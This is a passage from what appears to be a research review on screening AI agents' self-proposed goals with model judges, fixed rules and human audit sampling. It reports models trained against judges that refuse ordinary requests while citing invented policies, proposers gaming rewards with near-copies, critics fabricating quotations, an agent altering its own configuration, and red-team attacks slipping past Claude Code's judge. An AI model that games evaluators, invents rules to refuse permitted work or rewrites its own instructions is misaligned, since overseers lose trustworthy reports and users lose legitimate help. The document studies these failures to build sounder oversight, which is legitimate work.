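A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to earn high scores without doing what was asked. Liu and colleagues read over 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained under a reasoning judge. The model consistently refused ordinary requests, made up a policy that forbade them and added a favourable review of its own refusal. A large model that scored these outputs rated them highly, even after several rewrites of its instructions meant to catch the trick. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred the model's creative writing to a baseline from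 Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

A judge's agreement with the large model did not predict how training on its verdicts would turn out. A 14B judge that scored immediately agreed with the large model slightly more closely than a 4B judge that reasoned first (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the large model marked down the models trained with the 14B judge and gave undeservedly high scores to a model trained with the 4B judge. Reasoning judges that had not learned from the large model's written reasoning did not produce even these misleading high scores, and led to the same falling scores as judges that did not reason.

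The models' scores under the large judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. Lyu and colleagues stopped at 300 steps and Wang at 250 or earlier, so trials like theirs could miss a strategy that takes this long to find. In a goal proposal, the equivalent trick would be to cite a rule or permission that does not exist. More reasoning would not help a judge that reads only the proposal.

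### Systems that train the proposer

None of these experiments trained a model to propose goals. No published study appears to have trained a generator of open-ended goals on a safety judge's verdicts and then counted the harmful goals the judge approved. The closest work trains a model to propose exercises for itself or another model and rewards it for how useful they are.

Some of these systems don't use a model judge. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write and solve programming exercises. The model's reward for proposing an exercise was $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of its attempts that solved the exercise, or zero if all or none of them did. Ordinary software checked that each program ran, gave the same output twice and did not use certain risky software packages. Persuasive wording cannot get a bad exercise past these checks, but they cover only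 what a program can test. One version, based on Llama 3.1 8B, occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found alarming, and none of the checks was designed to catch it.

A proposer can exploit a mechanical reward too. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a theorem proposer whose reward was higher when practising on its theorem would change the solver in the same direction as practising on a reference theorem. The proposer could see the reference, and it learned to submit near-copies, many with only the names changed. After 75 rounds, near-copies made up 96% of the proposals that qualified for the reward. With a reward based only on difficulty, their share had fallen below 1% by round 40. *CompassPlay* suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the proposal's wording differed from the reference.

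*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a single 3B model as proposer, solver and judge, updating all three roles together. The judge scored each question for quality, and those below 0.7 out of 1 were kept out of the solver's practice pool. Training raised the model's average score over 22 benchmarks from 55.3 to 59.9, but only to 56.2 without the quality filter. The judge was therefore useful, at least for keeping out badly formed questions.

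There is less evidence that the judge remained reliable. Its reward depended only on whether it wrote its score in the right format, but it shared its weights with the proposer and the solver, so their training changed it as well. Chen and colleagues take the steady growth of the question pool as a sign that quality stayed high. But the judge decided what entered the pool, so the pool would also have grown if the judge had been becoming more lenient.

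Another weakness is that the proposer receives its reward, the average of the scores for quality, difficulty and format, even when the filter rejects the question. It receives 0.77 for a question with a quality of 0.3 that the solver always gets wrong, but 0.73 for a question with perfect quality that the solver usually answers well, with a difficulty of 0.2. The filter keeps the worse question out of the pool, while training encourages the proposer to write more like it. A developer who trains a goal generator would need to give rejected goals no reward.

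In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes practice theorems to help a solver with theorems it cannot yet prove. The proposer's reward is the practice theorem's difficulty multiplied by a judge's score for relevance and clarity, so even a very difficult theorem gets no reward if the judge gives it a zero. The judge does not change during training.

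Their results are the best evidence that a model judge can keep a proposer in check over a long run. Without the judge, over 80% of the practice theorems eventually had conclusions that joined several alternatives with "or", which made them harder but not useful. With the judge, that share stayed close to its level in the original theorems through about 200 rounds, and the solver went on to prove more of its targets. Neither measure depends on the judge's scores, so both are better evidence than the growth of Chen and colleagues' question pool.

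Relevance and clarity are probably easier to judge from the text of a theorem than harm is from the text of a goal. Bailey and colleagues had also corrected the judge against this proposer's output before the main experiment, in which it held up for 200 rounds. They ran a long trial, read the theorems the proposer wrote, and told the judge to penalize each fault they found.

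## Changing the judge, and limiting what it decides

Bailey and colleagues corrected their judge before the main experiment and did not change it afterwards. The developers of a gate in everyday use have to keep correcting its judge, because the agents it screens keep changing. The developers can also limit the damage from the remaining errors by giving the judge less to decide.

### Fixing the flaws that testers find

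Anthropic hardened auto mode in a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic a set that had got past the judge. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new judge on a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The new judge caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

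The second set makes this good evidence, because a judge corrected against known attacks might have learned to recognise only those. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the judge's weaknesses. Anthropic does not say whether false rejections rose.

The hardening also created some new errors. If the old judge missed a share $m$ of some kind of attack, and the same two rates applied to that kind, the new judge would do better only if

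$$0.5\,m > 0.02\,(1-m),$$

which means $m$ above about 4%. It would do slightly worse on anything the old judge had missed less often. That is a good bargain against a fixed set of attacks, but a generator that keeps learning could move to whatever the new judge misses. Apollo's attacks did not change in response to the new judge, whereas the model that Lyu and colleagues trained soon found another flaw when they blocked its first. To test for this, Apollo would have had to let a generator train or search against the hardened judge and then measure the misses again.

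### When repeated retraining settles

There is a mathematical theory of decision rules that people try to game. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well, and starts to admit pupils on that basis. Parents can respond by buying books that nobody reads. In the formal game, a player called Jury publishes a rule $f$ that accepts ($+1$) or rejects ($-1$) each case. A second player, Contestant, can change a case $x$ into $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and chooses $y$ to maximise

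$$f(y) - c(x,y).$$

Turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant will pay anything less than that.

Jury can allow for this if it knows the cost. Suppose each book costs 0.05 on this scale. A rejected family will buy up to about 40 books, so a school that wants homes with more than 100 books can ask for 140. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when costs have this simple structure. For general cost functions, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP.

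A language model can easily reword a goal. If every bad goal has an approved rewording, a judge that relies on wording cannot keep any of them out. The judge should therefore give more weight to features that the generator cannot change without giving up the goal. Hardt and colleagues make this point about spam, where removing a link to malicious software defeats the purpose of the message. Similarly, deleting a database requires permission to write to it, however the generator describes the goal. The analogy is imperfect because a generator may respond to a rejection by making its goal safer, whereas Contestant's changes in their model never make a bad case good.

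Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse what happens when the decision-maker keeps retraining. Let $\theta$ stand for the judge's parameters, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the proposals, with their correct labels, that result from using that judge. Each round of retraining chooses the best judge for the proposals that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

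where $\ell$ measures the judge's error on a case $Z$. Retraining has settled when the judge is already the best one for the proposals it produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single such judge if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the proposals shift for a given change in the judge, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the error curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the error changes with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the judge's distance from the stable judge by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

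In their simplest example of failure, the judge is a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 0 whenever the judge is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A gate could cycle in a similar way if its developers retrained it only on the latest proposals. It would learn to reject one kind of bad goal, the generator would switch to another, and the next judge would no longer reject the first. Keeping old cases in the training data should help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds.

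Language models probably do not meet the condition, which requires the judge's error to have a single, sharply curved minimum as the judge's parameters vary. The error of a large neural network does not have that shape. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly addresses this by modeling the data as dependent on the classifier's predictions instead of its parameters. But a small change in a judge's verdicts can still cause a large change in proposals, for example when a generator replaces one flaw with another.

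The theory also assumes that the generator always responds to a given judge with the same proposals, in every round. A generator that has learned something since the last round, or that runs on a newer model, may respond differently. Retraining might still work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also requires correct labels in every round, and for goals, people would have to provide them.

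The proposals can change even if the generator never learns from the judge's verdicts. A novelty-seeking generator will eventually propose goals unlike any in the judge's last test, so Sheth and colleagues' objection to certifying such a system only once also applies to its judge. They also cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the agent's own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later. A gate's developers would therefore need to retest the judge on recent proposals, even if they had changed nothing themselves.

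### Adding judges

Models share blind spots, which limits how much a second judge can add, even one from another company. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another; 100 people had labelled each item. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Their combined accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent votes would have achieved, and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent votes.

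A gate can instead require every judge on a panel to approve. Suppose three judges each approve 17% of bad proposals. If their errors were independent, all three would approve only 0.5%. With the error correlation of 0.56 that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured for three frontier models, and the same type of distribution as in the table on retries, all three would approve about 8%, which is still about half the rate for a single judge. If each judge wrongly rejects 0.4% of harmless proposals, the panel rejects at most 1.2%. The panel therefore reduces false approvals while adding few false rejections, as long as the generator is not adapting to it.

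The benefit may not survive training. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge approved it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. Llama was then tested on 187 former capitals that it could name before training and that had not appeared in the training questions. It answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, but could still name 94% of that group when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

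A majority vote of five judges did not prevent this. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the loss was 85% to 95% of the category. Overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem. For a goal generator, the equivalent would be to stop proposing a whole class of useful goals because several judges had rejected a few examples.

These were false rejections. False approvals of individual answers spread much less. The models memorised most of the wrong answers a judge had rewarded, each for its own question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. When a judge rewarded long answers, however, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The errors that spread were tied to a topic or style the model could recognise. A panel therefore protects a gate mainly against one judge's individual mistakes, and much less against a bias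 all its members share.

### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues kept their weaker judge unchanged and gave it an opponent's arguments to read. In their version of debate training, one model plays two roles, writing a solution to a maths problem and then a critique of it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If a share $r$ of the votes favour the solution, the solution's reward is $r$ and the critique's is $1-r$, so the model learns to find faults as well as to solve problems.

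The critic raised peak accuracy on new problems from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. It also kept accuracy near that peak as training continued, instead of letting it fall. This second effect is more useful because a developer with no correct answers to check against would not know when to stop training. Without the critic, the model learned to add fake commentary from the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With the critic, it did not learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts.

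The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every case by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training leads to such exploitation by default unless the critic is restricted in this way. The limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the first role reply to the critique restored much of the lost accuracy. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it was still rewarded for persuading the judge to reject them.

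This is the best evidence that any of these remedies can withstand continued training, but it comes only from maths. A judge can check a disputed step in a proof by working through it, whereas it can only estimate whether a goal would cause the harm that a critic predicts. Rewarding a critic for every rejection would also encourage it to object to harmless goals. And if the critic and the generator are the same model, it may miss the same dangers in both roles.

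### Keeping verdicts out of training

A developer could also withhold the judge's verdicts from the generator's training, so that the generator gets no reward for exploiting the gate. Useful training may be possible without those verdicts. Yue and Vance rewarded each model for giving the answer that most of its own samples from before training agreed on, without using a judge or the correct answers. On new questions, these models scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained on the correct answers. This method works for facts that a model usually gets right, but the goal a generator proposes most often may not be safe.

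Verdicts are hard to withhold completely because records of completed work reveal them indirectly. Hardt and colleagues similarly consider it unreliable to keep a decision rule secret, because outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. If developers compare several generators and keep the one with the most approvals, they select for the judge's errors without training anything. Using one judge for training and another for the gate helps only as far as their weaknesses differ, and Zhou's results with a panel suggest that those weaknesses partly overlap.

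Wahi came closest to this approach by withholding some test cases from the optimiser, the model that rewrote an agent's instructions. In the largest set, the optimiser had access to 81 cases but not to the other 19, and it received no information on which of those 19 had failed. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the first group and 10.5 on the second. These similar gains suggest that the optimiser had not simply memorised its cases, but they do not show that the agent had improved, because a language model judged both groups, and wording that made this judge more likely to pass a case would have raised both rates. No published study appears to have tested a goal gate that withholds its verdicts from the generator.

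### Rules that can overrule an approval

Wahi's rule for accepting changes gives fixed checks the final say over the judge. Let $S$ be the agent's current instructions and $p$ a proposed change. $M(p)$ is 1 if the change passes the mechanical checks, $T(p)$ is 1 if the judge approves it, and $R$ is the pass rate on tests. The system applies the change only if

$$M(p) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad T(p) = 1,$$

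and keeps it afterwards only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S),$$

where $S \oplus p$ is the changed instructions. The mechanical checks limit the number of edits and examples, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the result is still in a usable format. The judge cannot override a failed check.

Wahi adopted this approach partly because the judge had been so hard to improve. A judge of code quality, tuned on 15 software directories, matched the human scores exactly on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, it agreed with the reference scores only 51.9% of the time. If its scores for the first 15 stayed the same, it matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the difference may come from the labels, because people scored only the first 15 and a model calibrated against their scores labeled the rest. Even so, the result shows why it was important that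 Apollo used unseen attacks.

Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9% with the criteria unchanged. Four rounds of rewriting the criteria produced no improvement.

The rule has a serious weakness when applied to goals. The six harmful changes that Wahi's judge approved had also passed the mechanical checks, and only the comparison of test results caught them. A goal gate has no equivalent of $R$ until the agent has acted, when it may be too late. That leaves the mechanical checks, which catch only the problems their designers anticipated. For example, Wahi's search for instructions to run commands would miss an unfamiliar phrasing.

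Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, built a gate that depends much less on phrasing. Their agents use web pages, documents and email. Each type of action has a list of facts that must be true. Sending an email, for instance, requires a trusted recipient, content that the user intended and a permitted attachment. Separate programs check these facts against the page's code, the text visible on screen and the browser's accessibility data. The gate approves an action only if those programs have certified every fact on its list, and nothing the agent writes counts as evidence.

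Zhang and colleagues compared the fixed gate with five versions of a GPT-5.4 judge. The gate approved no unsafe actions, while the simplest version of the judge approved 99% of them. Giving the judge the list of required facts, asking for structured reasoning, and taking a majority of five verdicts all left the rate above 85%. A second round of deliberation lowered it to 79%, but that version allowed only 71% of harmless actions.

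The comparison favours the fixed gate because Zhang and colleagues assumed that every certificate was correct for these recorded tasks. Under that assumption, a gate that follows its rules exactly cannot approve an action whose facts are uncertified. The judges had to work out from the text which sources to trust, so the result shows the value of reliable evidence as much as the value of fixed rules.

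Tests in which the programs had to extract the evidence themselves are more informative. The gate approved none of 140 unsafe actions and all 60 harmless ones. In a live browser, it approved none of 85 unsafe actions and 30 of 35 harmless ones. These are good results, but Zhang and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves. When they attacked the checking programs directly, 15% of 1,500 attempts got through the gate. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did. Like Apollo's result, this shows resistance to a particular set of attacks. A simulated attacker that revised its approach up to five times after rejections also never got through, but it was not a model trained against the gate.

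Their analysis is useful because it separates the ways in which such a gate can fail. The chance that an unsupported claim gets an action approved is at most

$$\delta_{\text{schema}} + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \sum_{p} \varepsilon_p.$$

The first term is the chance that the list omits an important fact, the second is the chance that something bypasses the gate, and each $\varepsilon_p$ is the chance that a program certifies an unsupported fact $p$. With a 2% chance of an omission, no chance of a bypass, and three unsupported facts that each have a 1% chance of certification, the limit is 5%. Developers can measure and reduce each term separately, but doing this with a judge's opinion is much harder.

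Fixed rules can also be too permissive. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without review, and many of those rules effectively allowed any command. Auto mode now sets aside the broadest of these rules so that its judge still reviews the commands they cover. The judge also enforces auto mode's "hard denies", so a forbidden action can still get through if the judge fails to recognise it.

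### Which goals fixed rules can cover

Zhang and colleagues prove that developers can check whether a tool's list of required facts is complete if the tool has a finite set of effects that they can list, and each effect has a fact that a program can verify. GPT-5.4's first drafts of these lists for 12 new tools contained only 46% of the 50 facts that experts had specified, on a strict comparison. Automated repair and a final expert review, which took less than a minute per tool, raised this to 100%. This uses people's time efficiently because they review the rules once for each tool instead of reviewing every proposal.

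Few goals meet that condition as an agent first writes them, but many can come closer if the generator has to state what it will touch and how much it will use. The limits in this table are examples.

| Goal as first proposed | Version that fixed rules can check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Remove files that nobody needs | Move files in one folder, unopened for a year, to an archive that keeps them for 90 days | Whether anyone will need them after that |
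| Improve the team's software | Edit one project in a separate copy, without network access, and pass the existing tests | Whether the change does harm that the tests miss |
| Find out what customers want | Send one approved message to at most 50 people on an approved list | Whether the survey is worth their time |

In each case, the rules limit what the agent can affect but don't establish that the goal is good. These limits are enough for much routine work, where the worst permitted outcome is small or reversible. A judge or a person still needs to review goals that depend on influencing people's beliefs or decisions, such as persuading a client, because nobody can list all the effects of a message on its reader. Research goals also need this review, because rules can restrict the equipment and data an agent uses but not what it discovers.

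The limits also have to apply to a generator's goals combined. A survey of fifty messages is small, but a generator that proposed the same survey every hour would send 1,200 messages a day, even though each proposal would pass the rules.

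## How many approvals people must check

People can look for bad goals that get past a judge and its fixed rules by checking a sample of the approved goals, called the *audit sample*. What they can learn from it depends mainly on how many approvals they draw and how they draw them. The mathematics of sampling applies to anything that people can label good or bad, including goals, but the published tests of it come from content moderation and the grading of model outputs, not goal gates.

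### What a random sample can find

If a share $p$ of approved goals are bad and people check $n$ of them at random, the chance that they come across at least one bad goal is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At the rates assumed earlier for 10,000 proposals a week, the gate approves 9,877 goals, 17 of them bad, so the share of approvals that are bad, $p$, is about 0.17%. A random sample of 300 approvals, which takes ten hours to check at two minutes each, has a 40% chance of including at least one bad goal. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,740 checks, or 58 hours. If the generator learns to exploit the judge and $p$ rises to 2%, a sample of 300 has a 99.8% chance.

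| Approvals checked | Hours at two minutes each | Chance of a bad one if $p$ = 0.17% | Chance of a bad one if $p$ = 2% | Upper limit on $p$ if none is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16% | 87% | 3% |
| 300 | 10 | 40% | 99.8% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 82% | over 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 1,740 | 58 | 95% | over 99.9% | 0.17% |

The last column is based on the highest $p$ at which $n$ clean checks in a row would still be plausible. Setting $(1-p)^n$ to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this *rule of three* in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) that surgeons remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. Even 300 clean checks of the gate's approvals are consistent with up to 99 bad approvals a week, nearly six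 times as many as the example contains.

The rule also limits what a pre-launch test can show. A gate whose first 500 approvals were all good could still let through 59 bad goals a week. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that model behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in large-scale use.

With 300 checks a week, people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad goal from the steady leak within six weeks, but about 100 bad goals would have been approved by then. Finding one also gives only a rough idea of the leak's size. For one bad goal in 300 checks, the Wilson interval runs from 6 to 184 bad approvals a week.

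Counting the bad goals is a better way to recognise a failing gate. If the developers raised an alarm whenever a week's 300 checks included three or more bad goals, they would raise it in about 94% of weeks at $p$ = 2% and in fewer than 2% of weeks at $p$ = 0.17%. Small audits can reveal a failing gate, but they are poor at detecting or measuring a low, steady rate of bad approvals.

All these figures depend on drawing the sample at random. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out what can be concluded from the checked items without random sampling. If someone picked 300 approvals by hand and all were good, anywhere from none to all of the other 9,577 could still be bad.

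### Checking the riskier approvals more often

Auditors who check goals at random spend most of their time on ones that could do little harm. They can instead sample more of the goals that have high stakes, are unlike any earlier goal, or barely passed the judge's threshold.

Suppose signs like these mark a tenth of the approvals (988), and the marked group contains 12 of the 17 bad goals. If people check 200 marked goals and 100 unmarked ones, their chance of finding at least one bad goal rises from 40% to 94% in the same ten hours of work.

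The raw count now exaggerates the problem. People would find about 2.5 bad goals in 300 checks on average, a rate almost five times the true one. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by dividing each result by the chance of drawing it:

$$\hat B = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if goal $i$ is bad and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that goal $i$ had of entering the sample. A marked bad goal counts as 988/200, or about 5, and an unmarked one as 8,889/100, or about 89.

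The estimate is right on average but very uncertain, since finding a single bad goal among the unmarked ones adds 89 to it. Its standard error is 22 bad goals, hardly better than the 23 for a random sample of 300. Checking 100 marked and 200 unmarked goals would reduce the standard error to 18 but cut the chance of finding a bad goal to 75%. The best split depends on whether the developers mainly want to find bad goals or estimate how many there are.

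A poor split can make the estimated accuracy less reliable. Choi and colleagues simulated human checks of 200 of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, grouped by the confidence the model reported. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when they took equal numbers from each group, but 2.5 points when they took numbers in proportion to each group's size, which was almost as good as the best possible split. Grouping by confidence is valid even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because it affects only which answers people check. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends another split, with fewer human reviews wherever a model already predicts people's ratings well.

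Unequal sampling is practical with real documents. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes a check of software that redacts documents for race-blind charging decisions. To keep the work manageable, the researchers aimed to review 80 of 2,081 short documents and 20 of 2,798 long ones. Each short document in the sample stood for about 26 documents, and each long one for about 140.

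Pinterest runs a weighted audit every day. The company wants to know what share of views goes to posts that break a given policy, and Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain how it draws the sample. Each post has the weight

$$w = C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

where $C$ is its number of views and $s$ is a risk score from another model. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. A larger $\gamma$ would put more violations in the sample, but in simulations precision fell sharply once $\gamma$ exceeded about 2. The risk score never counts as a verdict, and the estimate corrects for each post's chance of selection, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In an audit of goals, $C$ could be the number of people or files that a goal might affect.

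The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every post some chance of selection, however safe it looks. An audit of goals needs the same protection, because a risk score can only pick out dangers that its designers foresaw or its model can detect. The generator might begin producing a kind of bad goal that none of the signs mark. If such goals grew to 2% of unmarked approvals, 100 random checks of that group would have an 87% chance of including at least one, while an audit of marked goals alone would include none.

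### Auditors who make mistakes

So far, the calculations have assumed that people recognise every bad goal they check. If they catch a share $s$ of the bad goals and wrongly flag a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the share they flag is $o = s\,p + f(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat p = \frac{o-f}{s-f}.$$

For example, suppose auditors flag 6 of 300 approvals, or 2%, and are known to catch 70% of bad goals and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless ones. The corrected estimate of the share of approved goals that are bad is $(0.02-0.005)/(0.70-0.005)$, or about 2.2%. If they flag only one approval, the formula gives a negative number, because 300 harmless goals would produce 1.5 false flags on average.

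When bad goals are rare, wrongly flagging harmless ones distorts the count more than missing bad ones. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items are violations and reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. The best-informed volunteers in Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues' test did far worse, refusing 14.2% of legitimate requests and approving 24.2% of bad ones. Auditors with those error rates would flag about 43 of 300 approvals at $p$ = 0.17% and about 46 at $p$ = 2%. Chance alone moves such counts by about six in either direction, so the auditors could not tell a working gate from a failing one.

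A second, more careful review of every flagged approval would remove most false alarms with little extra work, but it couldn't catch the bad goals that the first reviewer missed. With $s$ = 70% and no false alarms left, 300 checks would have a 30% chance of revealing the steady leak, instead of 40%, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 2,500 checks. The upper limit after $n$ clean checks becomes $3/(sn)$, or 1.4% for 300. Developers would need to estimate $s$ by testing the auditors on goals already known to be bad.

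### Adding a model's labels to people's

Another model could label all 9,877 approvals while people label a few hundred. One way to combine the two sets of labels is to estimate the model's error rates from the people's labels, then apply Rogan and Gladen's correction to the model's labels, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses them to estimate the model's average mistake instead:

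$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the share that the model flags of the $N$ approvals only it has labelled. The second is the average difference between the people's labels $y_i$ and the model's labels $f_i$ on the $n$ approvals that both have checked. Suppose the model flags 3% of the approvals that only it has labelled. Among 300 that both have checked, it flags 10 (3.3%) while people find 6 bad ones (2%). The model has overestimated by 1.3 percentage points, so the combined estimate is 1.7%. The estimate remains unbiased even if the model's labels are biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out.

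How much human work this saves depends on how well the judge's labels agree with the human labels. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the two sets. If the squared correlation is 0.5, people need to label about half as many cases.

A second judge auditing a gate is unlikely to do that well, because the only bad goals it reviews are those the first judge approved. Suppose each judge misses 17% of bad goals and their errors have the 0.56 correlation that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured. The second judge would then catch only about 37% of the bad goals that the first had approved. If it also wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones, Chen, Guo and Li's formula implies that its labels would reduce the number of human checks by about 21%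 at $p$ = 2% but by only 4% at $p$ = 0.17%, where the audit has to be largest.

Research on grading model outputs also gives little reason to expect large savings. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of correcting its verdicts can save more than half of the human labels. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another. Correcting the grader's verdicts took fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 of 56 pairings on text questions, and in none on questions with images. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a set of human preferences between chatbots and found that none saved labels, though one judge saved some on an easier set.

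Old human labels may also be unsafe to reuse. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan and Gladen's correction still works when the share of bad items changes, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. But the correction works only if the judge's error rates on good and bad items stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these rates can differ greatly between the models being graded. In biology, one judge's acceptance rate was 38 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 9 points higher when it graded Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models in that subject could rank them in the wrong order with high statistical confidence. Training a goal generator against a judge also changes the judge's error rates, so developers would need new human labels after each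 round.

The difficulty is greatest when developers want to certify that a failure is rare. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's labels to test whether a failure rate is below a set limit, allowing for uncertainty about the model's error rates. One of its illustrations tests a limit of 25% with 100 human labels and 10,000 model labels. A limit of 1% would be much harder to test. If $p$ rose from zero to 1%, the second judge in the example would flag only 0.36 percentage points more approvals, but 300 human labels would leave a standard error of about 0.4 points on its false-alarm rate. If people checked the same 300 approvals without error and found none bad, that alone would establish with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%.

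The second judge would be much more useful for choosing which approvals people check. It would flag about 55 of the 9,877 approvals, and about 6 of those would be bad. People could read all 55 in under two hours, whereas 300 random checks a week would find one bad goal every two weeks on average. Both judges would approve the other 11 bad goals, so people would still need random checks to have a chance of finding them.

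### Checking the results as they arrive

A gate's developers will want to follow the audit continuously and act as soon as something looks wrong. Ordinary significance tests are unreliable when used this way, because someone who keeps recalculating a test after every observation is certain to get a false alarm eventually (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

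Their alternative treats the audit as a series of bets. Let $p_0$ be the highest tolerable share of bad approvals and $p_1$ a higher share that the developers want to detect. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each check, so that after $t$ checks it is

$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{P(y_i \mid p_1)}{P(y_i \mid p_0)}.$$

If the true share is no higher than $p_0$, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the audit lasts and however often anyone checks the stake. Auditors can therefore treat a stake that reaches 20 as an alarm that the true share is above $p_0$.

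With $p_0$ = 0.5% and $p_1$ = 2%, each bad goal multiplies the stake by 4 and each good one by 0.985. If 2% of approvals were bad from the start, the alarm would take about 270 checks on average, which is less than a week at 300 checks a week.

This simple version reacts slowly if the gate works for a while and then fails. Ten weeks at $p$ = 0.17% would shrink the stake so much that an increase to 2% would typically take another eleven weeks to detect. Zhou and colleagues also tested versions that spread the stake over many possible starting points, so that a long good record does not delay detection of a new failure. The version that detected the most failures did this and also adjusted $p_1$ as results came in.

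The method lets auditors choose each case based on earlier results. In one test, an automated auditor searched for weaknesses in a system that extracted social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human labels 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and the auditor learned to concentrate on the categories where it was low. Some of the paper's audits needed only about 20 cases to reach a conclusion. Finding a goal gate's rare errors would take more, because these audits looked for failures affecting at least 5% of cases.

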